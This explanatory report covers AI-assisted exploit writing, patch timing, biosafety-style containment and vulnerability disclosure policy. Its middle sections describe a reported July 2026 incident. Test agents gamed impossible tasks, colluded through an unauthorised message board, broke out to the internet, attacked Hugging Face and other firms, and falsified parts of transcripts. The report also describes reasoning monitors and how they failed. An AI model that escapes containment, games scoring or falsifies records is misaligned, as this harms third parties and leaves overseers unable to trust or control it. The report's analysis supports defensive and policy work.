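A patch protects the people who install it, but attackers can use it to find the flaw it fixes, as in Ament and colleagues' Firefox experiment, and then attack anyone who has not updated. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) reports how much Anthropic's models speed up this process.

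The models received 18 fixes for the part of Firefox that runs web pages' code. Mythos Preview triggered 14 of the flaws and wrote working exploits for eight. The first exploit took just under an hour, and all eight took roughly 12 hours. Mozilla typically released the updated browser 19 days after publishing each of these fixes.

The model also received 21 Windows patches, this time without the source code. It wrote eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at an average cost of about $2,000. Microsoft's automatic update service typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of an organisation's devices, and forces a restart only on day 11.

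These exploits are only part of a real attack. The Firefox ones worked against a single component, not the whole browser, and the Windows ones work only if the attacker can already run programs on the machine. A criminal would also have to choose victims, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

Stronger models had their largest advantage in writing exploits. Claude Opus 4.8, running without its safeguards, triggered 11 of the Firefox flaws but exploited only two. On Windows it triggered 15 flaws and exploited none. Attackers may gain more than defenders from better exploit writing, because defenders often need only to find a flaw and understand it well enough to fix it.

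Defenders can also use exploits to decide what to patch first. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, but Mythos Preview triggered 13 of them and gained full control through one rated unlikely. This supports Zhuo and colleagues' argument that defenders need to know what an attacker could do. But a software company could find this out by using a general model under strict controls instead of training a new one to attack.

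### The PHP emergency

In October 2026, researchers using AI found two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. An attacker could use the flaws to run code on a server without needing a password. OpenAI said AI had found them before attackers did (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*).

According to Alspach's *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (2026), the researchers had planned to announce the flaws with the fixes, but details leaked early. PHP released patches on 21 October. EconoTimes' *PHP Patched Two Critical Flaws Amid AI Research and Exploit Attempts* (2026) reports that Amazon had recorded an attempted attack four days earlier, but could not tell whether it would have worked on a real system. The attacker might have heard about the flaws or found them independently.

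Many website operators then had trouble installing the fix. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators spending the day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the new version and how to check that it was running. Others took their websites offline as a precaution. Popular AI's *PHP2Shell* (2026) notes that AI had helped researchers build working attacks and test the fixes, but could not make thousands of organisations install them.

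Alspach reports that by the day of the patches, the security firm watchTowr had seen attackers trying to use both flaws, but it did not establish how many organisations they had compromised. As Popular AI points out, the shutdowns do not show that anyone had broken into the sites either. Finding the flaws was probably still a success for defenders, since the flaws had survived for years and a criminal who found them first could have used them quietly. But it also caused an emergency, which might have ended much worse if the leak had come before the fixes were nearly ready.

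### Who gains when finding is faster than patching?

Long before AI could hack, researchers argued about whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments for each side. Defenders design their own networks, can monitor them, and can put several barriers in an attacker's way. Attackers choose the target and the time and need to succeed only once, while defenders have to keep everything running and often need approval to make changes.

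Lohn concluded that AI would strengthen some of these advantages and weaken others, and that no single answer applies to the whole field. The balance also depends on what people measure. For example, attackers might succeed more often but do less damage each time, or defenders might prevent more attacks but spend far more money.

The more flaws defenders patch, the more of the attackers' options they are likely to remove. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws that are equally easy to find. Attackers find 10 of them and defenders find 50. If the defenders fix all 50, they will on average remove five of the attackers' 10. If they can fix only 10, they will on average remove one. The 40 unfixed flaws remain on a list that could leak, as the details of the PHP flaws did.

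Attackers and defenders probably find more of the same flaws than they would by chance, because some flaws are easier to spot and both sides may use similar models. By VulnCheck's count, duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from two in September to 1,670 in November. VulnCheck thinks other people found and fixed many of these flaws while the reports were waiting. If so, attackers could probably find them too. Patching a flaw is more valuable, and delaying the patch more dangerous, when attackers are likely to find it.

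Over several years, defenders could gain more than attackers, because a patch permanently removes a flaw from every machine that installs it. Programmers can also scan new code for flaws before they release it. Xiao and colleagues suggest rewriting important software in languages that prevent whole classes of flaws, which would help even where patching is slow.

Until then, defenders will benefit unevenly. A large software company has security staff working around the clock and can update its own products. A hospital may have a scanner that only the manufacturer can update, and only during a few maintenance periods a year. Better AI could protect the company this month while exposing the hospital to a new exploit, even though both need the same patch.

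### The biological formula with cyber numbers

Lipsitch and Inglesby's method can be adapted to a model trained to write exploits. All the values below are invented to show how the calculation works.

| In biology | In cyber | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a worker is infected in a year | Chance that attackers get hold of the model in a year | 10% |
| Chance that the infection starts a pandemic | Number of attacks they make with it in a year | 2,000 |
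| Share of the population infected | Share of targets that have not installed the patch | 25% |
| Deaths among those infected | Average loss from a successful attack | $100,000 |
| Not in the 2014 formula | Share of the loss that attackers could not have caused with other tools | 40% |

The expected harm from misuse is 0.10 × 2,000 × 0.25 × $100,000 × 0.40, or $2 million a year.

Suppose the model lets defenders fix 30 flaws a year that they would otherwise have missed, and that attackers would have found and used 5% of those, causing $2 million of damage per flaw used. The model then prevents $3 million of harm a year (30 × 0.05 × $2 million).

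So far, the model's benefits appear to exceed its harms by $1 million a year. But attackers can use any good model to study the 30 patches. If they turn 10 of them into exploits, and each exploit costs people who have not updated $150,000, that adds $1.5 million of harm. The project would then do $500,000 more harm than good.

If organisations install patches faster, so that only 12.5% of targets are still exposed, harm from misuse falls to $1 million and harm from attacks based on the patches falls to $750,000. The benefit stays at $3 million, so the same model now does $1.25 million more good than harm. The people at risk from software attacks can therefore affect whether a model's benefits outweigh its harms, whereas a biology laboratory's neighbours can do little to make an accident less serious.

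A laboratory accident is one event, even if its effects are enormous, but attackers can keep using a stolen model, and the developer cannot get it back. With these numbers, a theft would cause $20 million of harm a year for as long as the model gave attackers an advantage. If that lasted three years, the harm would total $60 million, so the 10% risk of theft in the first year alone would amount to $6 million of expected harm.

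The model's advantage might be short-lived. If an equally good open-weight model came out after six months, the added harm from misuse in the first year would fall to about $1 million and the benefit would roughly halve, because attackers and defenders could both use the open model instead. A developer that discounts the harm for this reason cannot fairly take full credit for the flaws its model finds.

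Most cyberattacks cause limited damage, but an average based on them can miss rare disasters. If one successful attack in 100,000 caused $10 billion in losses, perhaps by spreading automatically through hospitals or power companies, it would add $100,000 to the average loss. That would double the harm from misuse, though thousands of attacks might occur before one that severe.

As in biology, the answer depends heavily on values that nobody knows well. If the chance that the model is stolen is between 1% and 30%, and the share of the harm that attackers could not cause without it is between 5% and 80%, the expected harm from misuse is between $25,000 and $12 million. A regulator should not approve or refuse training based on a single such estimate.

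Many of the quantities needed to weigh the benefits and risks of cyber training can be measured within a year. Software companies know how quickly their customers install updates. A developer could give a general model and a specially trained one the same code and budget, then count the additional flaws the second finds that maintainers fix. Insurers could compare losses before and after a new kind of model appears. A developer seeking permission for another training run could publish these results for its previous run, including how many reported flaws remained unpatched.

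## Can a model be contained like a pathogen?

In the calculation with invented numbers, the expected harm from misuse rose in direct proportion to the chance that attackers got hold of the model. Laboratories have tried for decades to lower the equivalent chance for pathogens through graded precautions, background checks and government inspections, but some pathogens have escaped anyway. An AI developer has to prevent people from copying a model's weights, control what the model does during training and testing, and control how its own staff use it. Biology's methods suit the weights fairly well, but they are less useful for controlling a model's actions because they weren't designed to contain something that can look for a way out.

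### How laboratories contain pathogens

US laboratories follow a manual from the CDC and NIH, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, which describes four biosafety levels.

| Level | Typical agents | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Microbes not known to make healthy adults ill | Handwashing, laboratory coats, no food or drink |
| 2 | Microbes that cause treatable or moderate disease, such as *Salmonella* | Restricted access; safety cabinets for work that might splash or create a mist |
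| 3 | Microbes that can cause serious disease when people inhale them, such as tuberculosis bacteria | Two sets of self-closing doors, air that flows inwards, cabinets for all work with the microbe |
| 4 | Often fatal agents with few or no treatments, such as Marburg virus | Suits with their own air supply or fully sealed cabinets, in an isolated part of the building |

The right containment level depends on the experiment as well as the microbe. Growing bacteria in large volumes may require stricter precautions than studying a few cells.

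Laboratories that hold select agents must also, by law, register with the CDC or the Department of Agriculture. Everyone with access needs government approval, which includes an FBI check of criminal and other records. For the most dangerous agents, the laboratory must also judge whether each person is suitable and keep watching for warning signs. All registered laboratories must record what they store, where, and who has handled it, and immediately report any theft, loss or release. The government inspects laboratories and can suspend their registration.

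Congress tightened these rules in 2002, after someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and politicians and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist who worked with anthrax legitimately. Ivins died before any trial, and a National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to determine where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the danger came from someone with authorized access. Counting vials would not have helped much, because a person can take a trace of bacteria, grow more elsewhere and leave the count unchanged.

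Pathogens have also escaped by accident:

- In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer, died of smallpox after working one floor above a smallpox laboratory in Birmingham, England. Investigators never agreed on how the virus had reached Parker.
- In 2004 nine people in Beijing caught SARS and one of them died, after staff at a virology institute worked with virus that they wrongly believed they had inactivated.
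- In 2007 foot-and-mouth disease infected cattle near a research site in Surrey, England, probably because of leaking drains.
- In 2019 a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, used expired disinfectant, and its exhaust carried bacteria into the city. More than 10,000 people tested positive for brucellosis.

An escape rate cannot be calculated from these cases, because nobody knows how many smaller accidents went unreported. But the known or likely causes are ordinary, such as a faulty drain and old disinfectant, and a virus can escape through a laboratory's plumbing even if its safety cabinets are excellent.

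NIH wants to modernise part of this system. The draft biosafety policy in its *Request for Comment* (August 2026) would replace guidelines that are nearly 50 years old and mainly concern recombinant DNA. The new policy would cover all biomedical laboratory research that involves disease-causing microbes, genetically modified cells, toxins or prions and could pose a risk to human health. Low-risk work would face less paperwork. At institutions that receive any NIH money, the policy would also apply to projects with other funding.

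The comment period ended on 19 October, and the rules would take effect six months after NIH published a final version. The draft also proposes a centre to analyse incident data, according to CITI Program's *Draft NIH Biosafety Policy*. The Congressional Research Service found no single database of laboratory accidents, a gap the centre could start to fill, depending on what institutions had to report.

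NIH also asked whether its four risk groups for microbes are still a good starting point when scientists modify a microbe. AI developers have the same difficulty, since fine-tuning can make a model more dangerous than it was when they assessed it.

### Protecting the weights from theft

Running a stolen copy of an advanced model costs far less than training one. The US research organisation RAND (2024) cited an estimate of nearly $200 million for training Google's Gemini Ultra, and put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. By then, at least one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

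RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, security firms and AI companies, and defined five security levels that are now widely used in discussions of AI security.

| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, records of access |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights stored only on servers; outside security reviews |
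| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying difficult; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Extreme isolation of the stored weights |

RAND says only that a developer at SL5 could plausibly claim this protection. In 2024 it did not think off-the-shelf products could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state, so some of the measures still had to be developed. The first version of a detailed standard for this level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared in May 2026.

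A biosafety level depends on how dangerous the microbe and the work are, whereas RAND's levels describe how strong an attacker the system can resist. Developers therefore need another rule for assigning levels to models. *AI companies aren't planning to secure* reports that Google DeepMind has published one, which recommends protection between about SL2 and SL4, depending on the model's capabilities. The commentary objects that these are only recommendations and that the company gives few details.

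The size of a model's weights gives defenders an advantage that laboratories lack. If the weights fill 2 terabytes and the hardware lets only 1 megabyte per second leave the secure system, a thief would need about 23 days to copy them, even using all of that capacity. A scientist could carry enough virus in a pocket to start a culture. But copying weights, like taking a trace of bacteria, leaves the original in place, so developers have to monitor access and outgoing data rather than check for missing material.

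### How secure are the developers now?

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary from mid-2026, estimates that the leading developers' security is at roughly Security Level 3 (SL3). That would protect them from criminal gangs and disgruntled employees but not from well-resourced state hackers.

Outsiders cannot check this estimate. In *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, a specialist said that companies did not publicly state their levels and that weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops. Any company where this is still true does not meet RAND's standard for SL2. Participants at a July 2025 roundtable said that many AI companies had security closer to a university's or a start-up's, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026). Several experts there wanted to treat advanced AI more like advanced biological research,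 with stricter staff vetting and access controls, though participants acknowledged that this would be costly and hard to run.

Anthropic made several ordinary mistakes in the spring of 2026, similar to the use of expired disinfectant in Lanzhou. *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists a misconfigured website system that revealed information about Mythos Preview early, and the accidental publication of source code for one of the company's products. More seriously, an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview on the day Project Glasswing began. The group could use the model, but the commentary does not suggest that the group copied the weights.

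Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* aims to greatly strengthen the company's internal systems by July 2027. In May 2026 the company doubted that isolated networks would be practical within one or two years. By October it had built a prototype to find out how much such networks would slow its staff, though it had not concentrated on physical security. It also planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. The company says it cannot promise a specific level of protection against future attackers. It describes such targets as public goals, not hard commitments, so nobody outside the company can enforce the 2027 date.

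For a model that writes exploits, SL3 looks too low, because it leaves the weights exposed to the attackers best able to use them. Some states could build a similar model themselves, but stealing one would save them time and money.

Valuable training techniques could still leak from a company that protected its weights better. A later RAND report points out that these techniques are much harder to contain than the weights because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Protecting weights also doesn't apply to open-weight models, since their developers give the weights away. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) cites Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's argument that a developer can no longer withdraw access or update the safeguards after releasing the weights. Supporters of open models consider it an advantage that no single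 company controls who uses them.

### The break-in of July 2026

Strong security around a model's weights does not stop the model from acting through the tools and connections it has been given. In July 2026, OpenAI was running internal tests of several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 software flaws. It used weaker safeguards than on its public products to see the most the models could do. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

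Instead, many of the agents found a way to exchange messages, got online and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model that the company had never intended to release. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. Three days later, OpenAI's security staff received an alert about unusual activity, which they linked to Hugging Face the next day. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents also got into four other companies' services.

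Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

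The agents were mainly trying to get a passing score. Many had impossible tasks, because the flaw they were told to use could not be exploited in the required way. They soon found the right answers by cheating, but their reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained them. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the scoring worked, and less to steal the answers. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how answers were obtained, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

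OpenAI's analysis also suggests that the impossible tasks mattered. The 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A badly designed exercise can make a model harder to contain, an effect that a biosafety officer would not expect a badly designed experiment to have on a virus.

Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and left the message board, while others recognised that it was outside their task and took part anyway. Training for better behaviour may therefore reduce the number of agents that try to break out. But if 1% of 10,000 agents still try, that is 100 attempts, and one agent that succeeds can help the others if they can communicate.

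Wijk and colleagues examined transcripts and found that the agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of them. Investigators therefore need records that a model cannot alter.

This investigation was unusually open but limited. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, examined about 1,300 transcripts and relied heavily on AI tools that they described as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. The researchers also said they worried that harsh criticism might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, but they stood by their conclusions.

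### Missed warnings and OpenAI's response

OpenAI had received warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and found that agents had reached the internet without permission. An alert in June did not stop the tests either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. The people who fixed the immediate flaws and let testing resume in early July did not know what that team had seen in May.

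OpenAI had software that monitored models' written reasoning, but it did not run on these tests. The company says the software's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI improved the monitor using what it learned from this incident, so it may do worse on other kinds of misbehaviour. Forlini notes research showing that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect its aims.

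OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". It paused some training, required more monitoring, locked away the weights of the research model, and started building test environments in which no single failure should give a model access to the internet. It also began training models to stop and report a broken task, and to distrust instructions from other agents that have no authority over them. New rules state more clearly who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Forlini cites outside experts' estimates that computing for the investigation alone cost $4 million to $15 million. California has since sued OpenAI over the break-in.

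Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta had also seen models escape from test environments. It adds that AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions during cyber tests, including attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Two of the 19 actions involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and most of the rest came from Anthropic's Mythos 5.

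AISI had removed Mythos 5's usual safeguards and deliberately given it internet access, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The model therefore did not have to break out of containment, so the result is better evidence of what it would do with internet access than of how well any enclosure would hold it.

Zhuo and colleagues' plan to confine offensive agents to audited cyber ranges would need much better isolation than OpenAI had in July. The agents would be specially trained to attack, and the realistic software and networks that a cyber range needs would give them more possible ways to escape.

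### Models that stay inside the company

A company can keep a dangerous model away from customers and still use it every day. After a short internal review, Anthropic's employees used Mythos Preview heavily for coding and producing data before any outsider had access. The model could not change access permissions, but Anthropic acknowledged that the model had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions the company was worried about. Anthropic therefore relied on monitoring and evidence about the model's behaviour as well as restricted access.

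In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a stronger model called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that employees used it heavily and that the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic described it as one of many exploratory models that it trains but never intends to sell. The company also raised its estimate of the risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

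By November, some employees were much more worried. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be safely released, and that these models had been difficult or impossible to control in tests. Some thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees feared executives would put profit first.

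OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so had downsides. The spokesperson also said that Anthropic had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

Mills's sources were anonymous, and the article gives no test results showing how often the models got out of control, so it does not establish that every unreleased model is uncontrollable. But those who replied did not dispute the main concern, and the July break-in had already shown that an internal model could harm another company.

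Anthropic's spokesperson was right about keeping models internal. Keeping a model internal stops customers from misusing it, but does not prevent theft, and employees may give the model access to training systems that no customer could reach. Similarly, a virus in a biosafety level 4 laboratory is still dangerous even if nobody sells it. Outsiders may also not know that an internal model exists, in which case they cannot ask to test it.

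*Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes that developers keep a full inventory of internal models and give the riskier ones stronger protection than their public products. These might include versions without safeguards, versions trained to misbehave, and versions tuned to reveal the worst a model could do. A company that regards such a version as a research tool may never fully evaluate it. A biology laboratory would inventory a modified virus even if it planned to use the virus only for safety research.

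### How a model differs from a pathogen

| | Pathogen | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Needs a host or a suitable culture, and may mutate | Anyone with the weights can make exact copies at almost no cost |
| After an escape | Can spread between people without anyone's help | Stolen weights do nothing until someone runs them, but an agent that is already running can act by itself |
| Recovery | Laboratories can destroy their stocks, and health authorities can sometimes end an outbreak | The developer can delete its own copies but not the thieves' |
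| Reducing the harm | Vaccines, treatment and quarantine | Patches, new passwords and blocked connections |
| Inside the enclosure | Does not search for weaknesses | May search for weaknesses if that helps with its task |

Stolen model weights are harder to eradicate than most outbreaks. Health authorities ended the Beijing SARS outbreak by finding the patients and quarantining their contacts. Nobody could find every copy of a stolen model, because a copy on a disconnected disk can't be detected remotely.

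Unlike a pathogen, model weights cannot spread by infection. Thieves need costly computers to run a very large model, and its advantage fades. A model stolen in 2026 will probably look weak by 2028, although someone could still use it to attack any system that nobody had updated. Smallpox, by contrast, has become more dangerous in one respect since 1978, because countries stopped routine vaccination and most younger people have no immunity.

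Software patches offer some of the protection that vaccines do and usually take less time to develop. But once developers patch one flaw, a capable model can search for others, whereas a virus can't search for a new route of infection.

The last row of the table shows the most important difference for containment. Engineers can design a laboratory around fairly stable facts, such as the size of the particles a filter must catch. But developers contain models with software, and these models are very good at breaking software. A test environment that held last year's model may fail with this year's, because the newer one can find flaws in the environment.

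### Which biological practices would work?

**Graded levels** would work if developers graded tests separately from the security of model weights. RAND's scale covers theft of the weights, but July's agents got out without stealing any weights from OpenAI. A scale for tests could range from a model with no tools to one that practises attacks on realistic networks, with stricter isolation and monitoring at each step. Developers should also reassess the level during training and after fine-tuning, much as a biologist must reassess a microbe that has become more transmissible.

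Inventories would also help if they recorded every version of a dangerous model, where its copies were and which systems it could use. Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical AI development activities by January 2027, and to use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models. Vetting staff is still worthwhile because insiders can copy weights. But vetting doesn't address the risk from AI agents that do much of the work using their own access, so developers also need to limit each agent's permissions.

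The select agent rules require labs to report a theft, loss or release even if nobody gets hurt. An equivalent rule for AI could require a report whenever a model reaches a network or system it was not supposed to. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to report what its team saw in late May, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. An outside body might still have missed the significance, but it could at least have asked why testing had resumed.

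The reports would have to cover internal models. The Next Web points out that Europe's reporting rules may not apply to the research model behind most of the July activity. METR has called for independent investigations into which safeguards were active, whether agents deceived people or worked together, and whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that a full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests publishing basic facts from a narrower one first.

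Wijk and colleagues could enter OpenAI because the company invited them after the damage was done, whereas select agent inspectors can enter a lab without an accident or an invitation. Anthropic has promised to place independent evaluators inside the company, with deeper access than outside evaluators usually get. It also plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support such access.

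Inspectors of AI companies could also test the barriers directly. Biosafety engineers check air filters with harmless particles, and an inspector could similarly instruct a strong model to try to leave a test environment that has only a dummy system outside it. Inspectors would have to repeat the test with each much stronger model. A certificate that lasted three years, as registrations under the select agent rules can, would be out of date within months.

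The biological practices that do not carry over are mostly those used after an escape. A developer cannot quarantine everyone who has a copy of the weights or wait for the copies to die out, but it can warn the people whose software the model can attack. If a developer kept a list of the unpatched flaws its model had found, it could send the details to the maintainers within hours of discovering a theft, and they could first patch the flaws that the thieves were most likely to use.

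## What should be published and what withheld?

Biologists and security researchers have both argued for years about when to publish dangerous information. A paper on making a virus spread more easily may describe something that did not exist before the experiment. A software flaw, by contrast, is already in the program when someone finds it, and an attacker may have found it too, so keeping quiet can leave users exposed. AI developers face both situations, because they have existing flaws to report and a new model to release or withhold. If a developer's list of unpatched flaws leaked, attackers might exploit the flaws before maintainers could fix them.

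### The H5N1 papers

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier told a flu conference in Malta that his group at Erasmus MC had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. The group submitted its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group submitted one to *Nature* about a hybrid of H5N1 and the 2009 pandemic virus.

The US government asked its biosecurity advisory board, the NSABB, to read both manuscripts. In December the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and mutations that would let someone repeat the work. The board had no power to stop publication, but the journals were willing to consider the cuts if officials found a way to give the full details to scientists and health agencies that needed them.

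Officials never found a workable way to share the details only with selected laboratories. They would have had to decide which laboratories around the world should receive them. Freedom-of-information law might have forced officials to release the text anyway, and US export rules, which exempt published research, might have applied to the withheld material. Indonesia, where Fouchier's starting virus came from, also had a claim to the results, because countries had agreed in 2011 that those who share flu viruses should share in the benefits. In February 2012 a World Health Organization meeting, attended mostly by flu specialists and health officials, favored publishing in full after a delay over publishing with the methods removed.

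The NSABB met again at the end of March to consider revised manuscripts. These explained more clearly how knowing the mutations might help surveillance. They also made clear that the ferrets infected through the air had not died, a point many people had misunderstood. The board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Michael Osterholm, one of the six, complained that officials had arranged the meeting to produce that result. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, while the researchers' own halt on such experiments was still in force.

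The Dutch government also told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send the paper to an American journal. European rules control the export of technology for making certain pathogens, but they exempt basic scientific research and information already in the public domain. Fouchier applied under protest and received the licence in April 2012. Erasmus MC then went to court to establish that the group had not needed one, but lost in 2013 because the judges decided that the work had a practical aim and was therefore not basic research. In 2015 an appeal court set that judgment aside on procedural grounds, without deciding whether the group had needed a licence.

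People who had wanted to withhold the methods learned that review should start before a manuscript is finished. By the time the board read the papers, Fouchier had announced the result and the journals' reviewers had seen the details. US policy soon moved the first review to the funding stage. The virologists learned that governments could delay a paper for months without banning it, and that it is hard to explain an experiment's benefits once the public has heard only about its dangers. Neither side found out whether removing the methods would have worked, because no journal published a censored version.

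### Authors and journals under the 2026 policy

The July 2026 policy on high-risk biology leaves most publication decisions to journals. If a journal tells authors to identify such research in their cover letters, the authors must also describe their precautions, any funding conditions that limit sharing information, and the status of their institution's review. The United States Government also suggests, but does not require, that journals set up procedures for potential dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research, and says that editors "could consider" stricter review than usual.

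Funding agencies have more influence because they can make limits on communication a condition of a grant, and reviewers can count dangerous information among an experiment's possible harms. Part of the H5N1 argument then takes place while the scientist can still change the experiment. But the most dangerous result may be one that nobody predicted, and the scientist's plan may not help in deciding how to publish it. Universities must also avoid releasing information that compromises national security, and officials could interpret that requirement broadly enough to cover a paper like Fouchier's.

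Rules for journals would have little effect on AI companies, which usually announce new models on their own websites. No outside editor reads these announcements first, so each company would need to have its own reviewer or be required to consult one.

### Why do security researchers publish flaws?

In the 1990s many software companies ignored people who reported flaws privately. Some researchers responded by publishing every flaw immediately, which put pressure on the companies but informed attackers at the same time as users. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is a compromise in which the finder tells the maintainer privately and publishes the details once there is a patch or a deadline has passed. Google's Project Zero, a team that has looked for flaws in widely used software since 2014, helped make 90 days the usual deadline.

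A company has little commercial reason to fix a flaw that its customers have never heard of, but a deadline for publishing the flaw gives it one. In 2010 the economist Ashish Arora and colleagues reported that publishing a flaw made a patch nearly two and a half times as likely at any given moment. Deadlines can also backfire. In a 2015 dispute recalled by Tech Brew, Google published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft planned to release the patch. Google later added a grace period for companies that were nearly ready to release a fix.

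AI is shortening the deadlines. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced new deadlines for flaws that the company finds in other people's software. The table compares the new deadlines, from Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, with the old ones, from IT之家's *AI找漏洞太快* (2026).

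| | Reported before 2027 | Reported from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for high-severity and critical flaws | 90 days | 30 days |
| Deadline for other flaws | 90 days | 45 days |
| Deadline for flaws that attackers are already using | 7 days | 7 days |
| Wait for a maintainer's reply before calling in an outside coordinator | 30 days | 15 days |
| Wait after a patch before publishing full technical details | 45 days | 30 days |

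*Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Google's team will move to a 60-day disclosure deadline in February 2027 and a 30-day deadline in January 2028.

Anthropic's reason is that the old deadline was based on the assumption that two people were unlikely to find the same flaw within three months, and AI has made that more likely. For example, if the chance that someone else finds a flaw is 2% a month, it is about 6% over 90 days, which leaves time to write a careful patch. If AI raises the monthly chance to 20%, the 90-day chance is about 49%, and a 30-day deadline would keep it at 20%.

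But publishing an unpatched flaw reveals it to every attacker at once. A shorter deadline protects users only if it makes maintainers work faster, or if users can protect themselves without a patch, such as by switching off the affected feature. The threat of publication should speed up a company with engineers to spare, but it cannot give a volunteer more free time. Anthropic's policy partly allows for this. The company tries to agree on a manageable pace before sending many reports, includes a suggested patch where it can, and may give a maintainer who is making progress another 14 days. It will negotiate a longer schedule for flaws in critical infrastructure or in a technical standard.

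OpenAI, by contrast, sets no deadline by default, and its disclosure policy says it usually publishes only with the maintainer's consent. Volunteer maintainers may welcome that, but it gives a slow company no reason to hurry. A better rule might set a firm deadline for companies that sell the software and a flexible one for volunteers.

### Proof without details

Anthropic had to apply these rules on an unusual scale in April 2026. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wanted to show what the new model could do, but over 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched.

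Carlini and colleagues explained a few patched flaws in full. One was in FFmpeg, a program that decodes video. FFmpeg marks empty positions in a table with the number 65,535. If an attacker divides a frame into 65,536 slices, one real slice has that same number, and the program writes outside its allotted memory. The flaw had been exploitable in principle since 2010, though they thought it would be hard to turn into a working attack.

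For some of the unpatched flaws, Anthropic published only a general description and a hash of a document about the flaw. A hash is a string of characters that software calculates from a document. Working out the document from its hash is impractical, but anyone who later receives the document can repeat the calculation to confirm that the document hasn't changed. Anthropic promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw.

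The hashes show that Anthropic had written something by a certain date, but not that it described a serious flaw. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that this made some of their claims hard to verify. As further evidence, they reported that security contractors had checked 198 of the model's reports and given exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases. Anthropic had hired the contractors, but unlike outside readers, they could see the details of the reported flaws.

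The company has since put its hashes into a public ledger, which had 7,349 entries on 2 November. According to Anthropic, an entry at first shows only the hash and a date. The company adds the severity after it has told the maintainer, and the name of the software when the disclosure period ends. Withdrawn entries stay on the list, so Anthropic cannot quietly remove its mistakes.

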